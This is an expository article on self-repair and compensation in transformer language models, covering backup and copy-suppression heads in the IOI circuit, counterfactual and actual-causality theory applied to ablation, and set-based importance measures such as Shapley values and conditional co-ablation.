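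If the gain is a property of the trained network, it should be visible in the weights. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the unit's input weights, relative to 2,000 random units in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the gain ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment doesn't predict the gain's sign. It also correlates with a unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the gain, so it can't show that the weights encode the gain separately.

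The researchers then studied the IOI circuit, which others had mapped, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers. Seven of these follow the law, and all seven are counterweights: the copy-suppression head 10.7, the third name mover, and five heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups. Head 10.7 has a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest gain in magnitude.

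Three heads did not follow this pattern. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the core's signal largely through 10.7. When the researchers gave 10.7 the same doses as the core, its response became nearly straight. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response to the core.

### What the law leaves open

The law holds only over a limited range, since most responses level off past a dose of −1. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, but this range is not trivially short. It runs from the core's ordinary value on one prompt to its ordinary value on the partner prompt.

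The main experiments used a task with two possible answers and measured a single token. The researchers also selected units whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to read, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common either is in a whole model. The work is a preprint from October 2026, and other groups have had little time to check it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the law would not describe a unit that has near-zero gain and becomes active only under ablation, and that their results don't rule out such units.

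The two unresponsive heads, 10.1 and 10.6, may be units of this kind. They are among the four backups that closely resemble name movers. Of the other two, Ahmad and colleagues could not test 9.0, which is in the same layer as the core, and found a gain of only −0.018 for 10.10. The evidence for the law on this circuit is therefore strongest for copy suppression, which other researchers had already described as active in the intact model, and weakest for the heads that best fit the description of a backup. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the reference values a second way, all ten heads had reliable gains, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

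The dose scale may hide these heads' response because it changes only what differs between the two prompts. When the experimenter exchanges the names, the name movers still copy a name, but the wrong one. A backup that depends on whether any name has been copied would therefore receive much the same signal at every dose from 1 to −1, whereas ablation can remove the copying altogether. This would fit the earlier finding in *Copy Suppression* that most backups respond to something in the name movers' output other than the direction that raises "Mary".

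### The case for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant heads that become active once the name movers fail. The best argument for their view is that a component that lowers the right answer's logit by 0.4 can restore only 0.4 by stopping, so any further increase has to be positive support. As a group, the eight backups already favoured the right name in the intact model (+0.57), so their rise to +1.68 added support instead of ending opposition.

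The rise doesn't show that the name movers had no effect on the backups beforehand, since a group with an own term of 1.68 and a gain of −1.11 would produce the same two numbers. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers progressively and found that the backups' response grew with each step. Both a proportional response and several dormant heads with different thresholds would produce this pattern.

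Gupta and colleagues separated the two kinds of compensation in GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost logit difference. Copy-suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by 0.41 before the removal, and they lowered it by 0.32 less afterwards. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the final normalisation accounted for the rest. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, these other components supplied at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads. The 0.51 is a net figure for all the other heads and MLP layers, so it may include some that only opposed the answer less.

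They also prevented the compensation in Pythia models. After damaging the heads that copy the name, they fixed the outputs of selected backup heads to their values in the intact model, and then also fixed those of the copy-suppression heads.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and copy suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
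| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, holding the backups fixed made little difference, and nearly all of the damage appeared only when the copy-suppression heads were held fixed too. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, holding the backups fixed did more harm. The balance between released opposition and added support therefore varies between models, even on one task, so neither alone describes self-repair in all of them.

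Gupta and colleagues also removed the damaged heads' output from the input of selected backup heads only. The backups' contribution hardly changed, although it had risen when they removed that output for every component. These backups must therefore respond mainly to changes that other components pass on. Comparing the core's output vector with a later unit's input weights would miss such an indirect connection.

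Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when the model is intact, so their copying is not only a response to damage. On IOI prompts, they also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, from before the name movers had written to it, and the backups began to copy names. Something written to the residual stream between that point and the backups' usual input must normally suppress the copying.

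This reduces the disagreement between the two views. If the name movers' output suppresses the backups on ordinary IOI prompts, then the connection between them is active before any ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues claim. It is still unknown whether the backups' contribution rises steadily as that output weakens, or only once it falls below some level. Reducing the name movers' whole output in small steps, instead of exchanging the names, would test this for each backup separately.

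### Why training might produce compensation

McGrath and colleagues point out that a language model is never ablated in ordinary use, so an ability to withstand ablation looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the ability came from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so favors networks that have substitutes for any one activation. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random, and it still showed the Hydra effect.

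This shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis. Dropout could still influence models that were trained with it. Ruling that out would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation, a conjecture they call "natural dropout". Training adjusts all the weights at once, and some updates may accidentally break a component. If this happens often enough, networks that keep working despite a broken component would have an advantage during training, even though this ability is useless afterwards. McGrath and colleagues report no observations of such failures. They also mention a possible alternative, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, but they do not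 explain how it would lead to compensation.

Both proposals assume that compensation exists because robustness is useful. But if later components already oppose earlier ones when nothing is damaged, compensation could be a side effect of that opposition, which would itself need explaining. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in the base versions of their four models, so the cause must lie in pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

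Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the final logit difference and later heads correct it. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict at that point. In the four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average logit difference on IOI rose above its final value and then fell. In the two larger models, it was highest at the output. Copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. On this account, ablating the heads that cause the overshoot makes the correction unnecessary, so the correcting heads write less.

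Gupta and colleagues examined four of the models at about ten points each during training to see whether suppression and overshoot develop together. The strength of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. They note that this doesn't show that one caused the other, and that the measured overshoot depends on how the intermediate predictions are calculated. The two quantities are also partly linked by arithmetic. If late heads subtract from the logit difference and nothing else makes up for it, the value just before them must be higher than the final one.

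Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers each reduce the remaining error in a draft prediction carried by the residual stream. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. The earliest one copies it and also writes a signal that the copying is done, so the later heads contribute little. Ablating the first head removes both its copy of the name and the signal, and one of the later heads then copies the name. Compensation would then follow from the way the model normally builds its predictions, and training would not need to reward robustness.

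The hypothesis fits the observation that predictions form gradually over many layers and can remain fairly accurate without the last layer. It also fits the behaviour of the backup name movers, which can do the same job as earlier heads but do little when those heads have already done it. It also predicts negative gains, because a layer that corrects the remaining error has less to add when earlier layers have supplied more.

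Rushing and Nanda looked for direct evidence by adding a head's output to its own input and running the head again. If the output contains a signal that the work is done, the head's direct effect should fall. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, its direct effect fell, and the fall was proportional to the amount added. But the direct effect of other heads rose, and some heads showed a mixture of both, so the experiment supports the hypothesis only for certain heads.

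Other evidence counts against the hypothesis as a general account of self-repair. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo repair, and the S-inhibition heads are part of a fixed sequence of steps rather than a process that repeatedly improves a guess. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, or too resource-intensive for several heads to share. Without an independent way to recognise such tasks, we can't use the hypothesis to predict where self-repair will occur.

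Training may not be needed to explain some compensation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds partly because of the repair caused by the final normalisation. They think other cases may also be side effects of putting the model in an unnatural state. That explanation is less plausible for the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured, because those units changed steadily while the core stayed within its ordinary range of values.

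### Changes that require further training

All the compensation described so far occurs within a single run, while the weights stay fixed. Networks can also reorganise during further training, which uses an error signal to adjust the weights. Researchers sometimes describe both as recovery, but a model running with an ablated head has no error signal to respond to.

A component's role can change even without damage. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for several tasks, including IOI, through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that filled a given role sometimes changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A list of important heads may therefore go out of date even if the explanation of what the circuit does remains correct.

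In a more recent study of training, Gupta and colleagues identified the copy-suppression heads afresh at each point instead of assuming that the same heads kept the role. In some models suppression grew and then levelled off or declined, so the amount of opposition that an ablation could release also depends on the stage of training.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) permanently pruned the neurons most associated with a concept, trained the models further and tracked where the concept reappeared. Performance recovered quickly. Some advanced concepts moved to earlier layers, and neurons that already represented similar concepts took on the pruned one, so the neurons' existing roles influenced where it returned. But the recovery depended on retraining, so it is not evidence that the pruned model could have compensated on its next run. A model that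 shows no self-repair may still relearn what it lost.

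## Redundant causes and the counterfactual test

Ablation seems a good test of importance because we assume that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The philosopher David Lewis made this assumption precise in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he defined an event e as causally dependent on an event c if e would occur were c to occur, and would not occur were c not to occur. When both events happened, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs checking. Lawyers use the same idea as the "but-for" test, according to *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015).

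Ablation applies this test to a component. When the model gives the right answer, the experimenter replaces a head's output and checks whether the answer stays right. If it becomes wrong, and the replacement value did not itself cause the error, the answer depended on the head. If it stays right, the head may still have been a cause. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

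### Two rock-throwers

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock accurately at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, the breakage is overdetermined, because each throw is sufficient to cause it. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so under the counterfactual test her throw was not a cause. This is plainly wrong in the second case, where only her rock touched the bottle.

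Lewis set overdetermination aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about it. For preemption, he defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Suppose two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire after seeing the first shoot. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin taking aim, because the second would have fired instead. But it depends on the bullet in flight, since the second has given up by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin taking aim. The definition therefore counts the first assassin's action as a cause of the death. It fails for Suzy, because Billy's rock is still on its way while hers is in the air, so the breakage never depends on her rock.

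Backup heads are more like the second assassin. A name mover's output keeps the backup from contributing and stays in the residual stream. If an experimenter deleted that output only after every later component had read the stream, the backup would stay inactive and the right name's logit would fall by the name mover's direct effect.

### Holding a backup at its actual value

Three on-off variables are enough to model this case. A is a name mover, which is on. B is a backup, which turns on only if A is off. Y is the right answer, which appears in the output if A or B is on.

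| Intervention | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A switched off, B free to respond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A switched off, B held at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B switched on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation of A is the second row, and it finds no effect. Halpern's definition, which revises two earlier ones that he developed with Judea Pearl, also allows the third. It is a definition of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes what. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

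1. X really has the value x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and changing X to some x′ prevents the outcome.
3. If X stands for several variables, no smaller group of them meets the first two conditions.

The held variables, their values and x′ together form a witness, though later writers also use the word for the held variables alone. Holding B at 0 is a witness for A, so A is a cause of Y. B's being off is not a cause, because switching B on leaves Y at 1 whatever else the experimenter holds. When no variables are held, the definition reduces to the but-for test. Every but-for cause therefore counts as a cause under the definition, as do some causes that fail the but-for test.

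The two earlier definitions let the experimenter set other variables to values they did not have, for instance by supposing that Billy never threw. Halpern allows only their actual values, arguing that people who blame Suzy point to the fact that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

### Causes that are active together

Now suppose B doesn't depend on A, so that both are on and either alone would produce Y. Switching A off leaves Y at 1. Holding B at its actual value doesn't change this, because that value is now 1 and keeps Y at 1. The same is true with A and B exchanged, so neither is a cause alone. Switching both off sets Y to 0, so under Halpern's definition they are jointly a cause, and each is part of a cause. If Y had required both, each would have been a cause by itself.

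Calling something "part of a cause" gives no idea of how large a part. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a degree of responsibility for this purpose, with the example that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the formula

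responsibility = 1 / (1 + |Γ|)

where Γ is the smallest set of other variables that must change before changing this one alters the outcome. With A and B both active, B must go off before A makes any difference, so A's responsibility is 1/2, and so is B's. A voter in the 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch sides first, which gives 1/6. In the backup model A's responsibility is 1, because B only has to stay where it was.

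The formula counts variables but doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Two heads that add 3.0 and 0.1 to the logit difference both have a responsibility of 1 if removing either one flips the answer. The smallest set is also hard to find in a large model. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility is intractable even when every variable is binary.

### Redundancy in language models

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory along with its faults. He argues, among other things, that ablating components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. If two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, either one alone may bring the third close to its maximum. Removing just one then changes little, so a search that tests them one at a time would discard both. The two neurons may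 still do different jobs. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may look interchangeable on prompts about countries, and telling them apart would require more varied prompts.

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and says that simple ablation would find the active head and miss the backup. In the three-variable model, ablation finds neither, because ablating A leaves Y at 1. Mueller's claim holds only where the backup replaces only part of the lost effect, though that appears to be usual on ordinary text.

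Mueller argues that these omissions aren't random, which makes them harder to accept as a tradeoff for searching thousands of components. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, explanations based on ablation will leave out the more redundant kinds in particular. This is a good reason for concern, but Mueller hasn't measured which kinds these might be.

Another reply is that the rock-throwing examples are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous, so a redundant component should still have some effect. Lewis took a similar approach in 2000, when he redefined causation in terms of influence on whether, when and how an event occurs. A small change to Suzy's throw alters how the bottle breaks, but a small change to Billy's has no effect. Weakening a name mover slightly would likewise reveal its influence if its backup stays inactive until most of the signal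 is gone. Such a small change would not help with a counterweight, which offsets the same proportion of a small change as of a large one. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns continuous effects back into a yes or no.

Mueller also concedes, more damagingly, that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components push the same way, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Mueller cites the success of pruning as evidence that redundancy is common, but a deletion may do little harm for several other reasons, including self-repair.

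Whether two heads overdetermine an answer also depends on the output measured. Suppose each head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0, for a total of 3.0. Removing one head leaves 1.0, so the right name still wins, and removing both leaves −1.0. The heads therefore overdetermine the answer as measured by accuracy, even though ablating either one lowers the logit difference by 2.0. The logit difference itself can be overdetermined only if some step saturates, such as a neuron near its ceiling or an attention pattern that is already fully concentrated.

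Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, switching a component off where it is active and on where it is not. Switching components on, like denoising, finds both A and B in the symmetric model. Mueller considers other theories of causation but keeps the counterfactual one, partly because researchers can run counterfactuals in a network but not in a clinical trial.

### Dependence is not transitive

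Mueller's other criticism is that the output can depend on component B, and B on component A, without the output depending on A. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

Erasure in a transformer has the same structure. The erasing component's output depends on the early signal, and the model's output depends on the erasing component, yet removing the early signal doesn't change the model's output. So even when two successive connections in a circuit diagram are real, ablating the first component may not change the answer.

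Lewis defended transitivity, which his treatment of preemption required. He insisted that the boulder did cause the survival, and he thought people resist saying so because they confuse boulders' general tendency to kill hikers with what happened in this case. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), which presents an earlier version of Halpern's definition, rejects transitivity. The dispute over the word "cause" matters little for an ablation study, because ablation measures dependence, and Lewis agreed that the survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

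Hall distinguished causation by production from causation by dependence, which the dispute conflates. According to *Causes and Explanations*, only causation by production is transitive. The distinction fits the name movers well, because they produce most of the answer, in the sense that they write it, even though the answer hardly depends on them.

Mueller takes from Halpern two conditions that together guarantee transitivity in a causal chain: every path from A to the output passes through B, and A can bring about every value that B can take. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a study of explanations for database queries, requires only the first condition under its own definition of causality. An example from Douglas Ehring shows why the second can matter. Potassium salts turn a flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts act only through the flame, but they can change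 only its colour, so the ignition doesn't depend on them.

Mueller expects few heads or neurons to be bottlenecks, because the number of routes between two components grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, and Mueller concludes that chains through it would be transitive. But the stream meets only one of the two conditions for transitivity, because a single head can't put it into every possible state. A head that writes only in directions that no later component reads changes the stream but not the answer.

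Mueller re-examined a published circuit in Pythia-70M to show what a search can miss. The circuit continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Its nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a layer's activations into more interpretable parts. One node, in the attention output of layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming connections. The original search kept only features that affected the model's output, so it did not show how this one arises.

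Mueller repeated the search with the succession feature's activation as the target. It found a chain in which layer 0 features detect particular numbers, layer 1 features detect runs of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detect increasing runs. In a parallel chain, the first features detect commas and later ones detect only commas inside lists of numbers. The search also returned features that respond to numbers in citations, but these may have appeared only because of the texts used.

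This example covers one feature in a very small model, with labels that Mueller assigned by hand. It is good evidence that a search aimed at the output can omit the steps that build an important feature. It is weaker evidence of non-transitivity, because the early features' effect on the output may have been too small to pass the threshold rather than cancelled out. Mueller advises researchers to read each connection as a local claim about two nodes, and to keep some local dependencies when they want to understand how a model will generalise. For pruning or editing, the components that affect the output may be enough.

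### Frozen components as witnesses

Researchers who freeze a downstream component during an ablation are holding a witness, whether or not they use the word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the connection explicit. Their noising effect for a component or group Z, with a set W of later components held, is

Y(x, Z(x), W(x)) − Y(x, Z(x′), W(x))

where x is the original prompt and x′ the altered one. The first term is the ordinary output. In the second, Z takes its value from the altered prompt, W keeps its original value, and everything else recomputes. If W is empty, this is the usual total effect with the sign reversed. If W contains every later component, it is the direct effect.

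Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many randomly drawn sets. On IOI, this averaging reverses the order of the two groups of heads.

| Group | Score with nothing held | Score averaged over witness sets |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

When no other components are held fixed during ablation, the backup heads appear to matter about five times as much as the name movers they back up. Mueller's prediction that ablation finds the active cause therefore fails on the standard example. Holding some later heads fixed raises the name movers' score eightfold but changes the backups' score little. Six of the eight backups are in the last two layers, which leaves few later components to compensate when the backups are ablated.

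The backups' score of 0.60 or more also shows that the three-variable model is too simple. In that model, B contributes nothing while A is on, but the real backups as a group already favour the right name in the intact transformer, so the circuit combines preemption with ordinary addition.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the ranking with witnesses as the intuitive one. It agrees with the direct contributions measured earlier, but it does not confirm them fully independently, because freezing more of the later components brings the measure closer to a direct effect. The comparison does establish that the response of later heads accounts for the name movers' low score.

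### How the choice of witnesses affects the verdict

A critic can object that experimenters get the verdict they want by choosing which variables to hold fixed. Halpern's own examples show how sensitive the definition is to the choice of variables. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would start the fire. If the model includes only the lightning, the match and the fire, then the lightning and the match together are a cause. Now add a variable for "the match alone starts the fire", which is true only if there is a match and no lightning. The fire occurs in the same circumstances as before, but the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match isn't part of any cause. The new variable works like the backup B.

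Halpern defends this result, arguing that anyone who adds the variable must care whether the fire came about through lightning. In a similar step, one could settle the rock-throwing case by adding a variable that records whose rock broke the bottle, but *Causes and Explanations* concedes that this "borders on cheating", because it almost writes the answer into the model.

Transformer researchers have less room to invent variables, because the architecture fixes the components and experiments can show whether one responds to another. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that such evidence should be compulsory, so nobody should dismiss a possible cause as preempted unless a further variable shows that something blocked it. Rushing and Nanda's experiment on the backup name movers supplies such evidence, because the backups began to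 copy names when they read the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it.

The alternatives that the experimenter considers can also change what counts as a cause, even when the actual events are the same. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, Halpern's definition makes her the only cause of his death. If her only alternative was half a dose, Bob would still have died from the two half doses, and Jane and Julie are jointly a cause. The replacement value in an ablation corresponds to Julie's alternative, so zero and mean ablation can give different results about which heads are causes even when the experimenter holds the same components fixed.

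The hardest choice is which later components to hold fixed. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern acknowledges that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralised a threat it had brought about.

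Copy suppression puts name movers in the same position as the bodyguard, because they offset suppression that they caused. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. Freezing 10.7 at its actual value while ablating the name movers keeps this suppression in place, which increases their measured effect. Freezing a backup head also increases their measured effect, because the backup can no longer replace their contribution. A single score with both kinds of head frozen doesn't separate these two increases.

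Halpern proposes disregarding hypothetical situations that are less normal than the actual one. In a transformer, this would require deciding which combinations of activations count as normal, and witnesses make that harder. Dyrkolbotn points out that the situation used to clear Billy, in which he throws accurately but misses an intact bottle, is impossible under the causal model itself. Switching A off while holding B off is impossible in the same way. The frozen run shows what A contributed, but the network could not produce that run unaided.

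Researchers who average over witness sets don't have to pick the components by hand, but they must still decide how many to hold fixed, and random sets mix backups with suppressors. The best setting also varies between models. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used witnesses to search for circuits, holding every eligible head fixed made the circuits worse on all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures. The team suspects that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they haven't tested this.

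## Importance as a property of sets of components

Freezing a backup keeps it from making up for a missing head. Removing the backup too also prevents this, but the damage then comes from losing both components, and losing either one alone may do little harm.

Let D(M) be the damage from removing all the components in a set M at once, measured, for example, as the fall in the logit difference. D is a set function, meaning it assigns a number to every set of components. Ordinary ablation studies mostly measure D for single components.

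### Two heads

In an invented example, a model has two heads of interest, A and B.

| Heads removed | Damage |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |

A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Adding the joint removal makes several other measures possible.

The interaction is the part of the joint damage that the separate damages don't account for:

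D(AB) − D(A) − D(B) = 3 − 0.1 − 0 = 2.9

An interaction of zero means removing both heads does as much damage as the two separate removals combined. A positive interaction means each head can at least partly replace the other, and a negative one means losing either head already does some of the damage of losing the other. Here nearly all the damage occurs only when both heads are missing. But the interaction is a single number for the pair, so we can't tell from it which head performs the function in the intact model.

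B's effect after A is removed is D(AB) − D(A) = 2.9, which equals the interaction only because removing B alone does no damage. A's effect after B is removed is 3.0. These conditional effects show how much the model relies on each head after losing the other, but they add up to 5.9, almost twice the damage from removing both.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the joint damage among the heads without counting any of it twice. Each head's share is the extra damage its removal causes when the heads are removed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

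| Order of removal | Charged to A | Charged to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| B, then A | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The Shapley values, 1.55 and 1.45, add up to 3, but no removal in the example does either amount of damage. Two heads that never affected each other would have the same Shapley values if removing them separately did damage of 1.55 and 1.45.

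Gong and colleagues measured a real case on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the intact logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat each group as a single component, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint damage. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was close to the sum of the separate damages. Even without any of the eleven heads, the model kept about half of its logit difference, so other components must also support the right name.

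### Larger sets

For any set T, the interaction among all its members is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, and |T| is the number of components in T. This is the Möbius formula. For a single component it gives the ordinary ablation damage, and for a pair it gives the interaction calculated above. For three components it gives

I(ABC) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

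which is the damage that neither the single components nor the pairs account for. Adding up the interactions of all the non-empty subsets of a set gives back the set's damage exactly. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so A's share in the example is 0.1 + 2.9/2 = 1.55.

Measuring every subset of components is difficult because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 4,096, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Measuring only pairs is feasible, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it can miss redundancy completely. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one or two has no effect. Every pair then has an interaction of zero, and only the three-way interaction shows that the heads matter.

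### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost by asking a narrower question. Given a set S of components that is already known to do a job, which other components matter more once S is gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each candidate u from the intact model and records how the logits change. It then removes S, removes u as well, and records the further change. The score is

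score(u) = E(change from removing u after S) − E(change from removing u alone)

where E measures the size of a change v across the whole vocabulary:

E(v) = Σ p(t) (v(t) − v̄)²

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. The researchers average E over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, and changes to the logits of likely tokens count most. Computing E doesn't require the right answer.

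A head scores zero if removing it has the same effect before and after S is removed, however important the head is. A head that only opposes the answer less after S is removed gets a negative score, because its effect has shrunk. A high score therefore indicates that a head's influence grew, as we would expect of a backup.

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model can't distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Let q be 1 while S is present and 0 once it is gone. A backup and an irrelevant head both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

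z = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where b is the backup's activation and w is the set of logit changes that produces the answer. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing either head changes nothing and the gradient for each is zero. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup then loses w, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

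Their second proof concerns what the conditional measurement contains. The damage from removing u after S is D(S ∪ u) − D(S). If we write both terms as sums of interactions, every interaction that doesn't involve u appears in both and cancels:

D(S ∪ u) − D(S) = D(u) + Σ I(R ∪ u)

where R runs over the non-empty subsets of S. The growth in u's effect is therefore the sum of all its interactions with S, of every order. Gong and colleagues prove this for the whole vector of logits. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 evaluations beyond the intact run, while measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers needs 567.

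Different interactions can produce the same sum. Suppose S contains two heads and a backup supplies 1.0 when needed. If the backup responds to the loss of either head, it has an interaction of 1 with each and a three-way interaction of −1, which sum to 1. If it responds only when both heads are gone, its pairwise interactions with them are 0 and the three-way interaction is 1, so the sum is again 1.

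#### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and tested whether the score ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
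| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

The comparison between the two states matters most, since measuring only the damaged model gives an AUC of 0.758. Which heads are removed also matters. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the logits. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size isn't enough to reveal the backups.

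Only four of the eight documented backups are among the top eight heads, so the ranking is less precise than its AUC suggests. The other four heads in the top eight may not all be mistakes, since the documented list may be incomplete. When Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups.

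The change in direct contribution scores higher but requires the researcher to specify the right and wrong names. It also closely resembles the measurement that originally identified the backups, which gives it an advantage on this test. Its top eight heads repeatedly include 10.7, a negative name mover whose direct contribution rises when it stops opposing the answer. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish heads that stop opposing the answer from heads that add support for it.

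The real backups can also be detected in the intact model. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only scores based on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The backups give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads, and ranking heads by this weight identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93. Neither measure requires an ablation, but the attention measure depends on knowing what a name mover does.

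The backups are also somewhat active in the intact model, where removing one lowers the logit difference by 0.047 on average. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, this average drop grew almost evenly, to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, though an average can hide different thresholds.

#### Other circuits and models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so the evidence beyond this circuit is indirect. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of head in turn, using three prompt forms for each, and measured how much repair was lost when they froze each remaining head. The score correlated positively with this loss in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, too weak to reliably predict how much each head contributes to repair.

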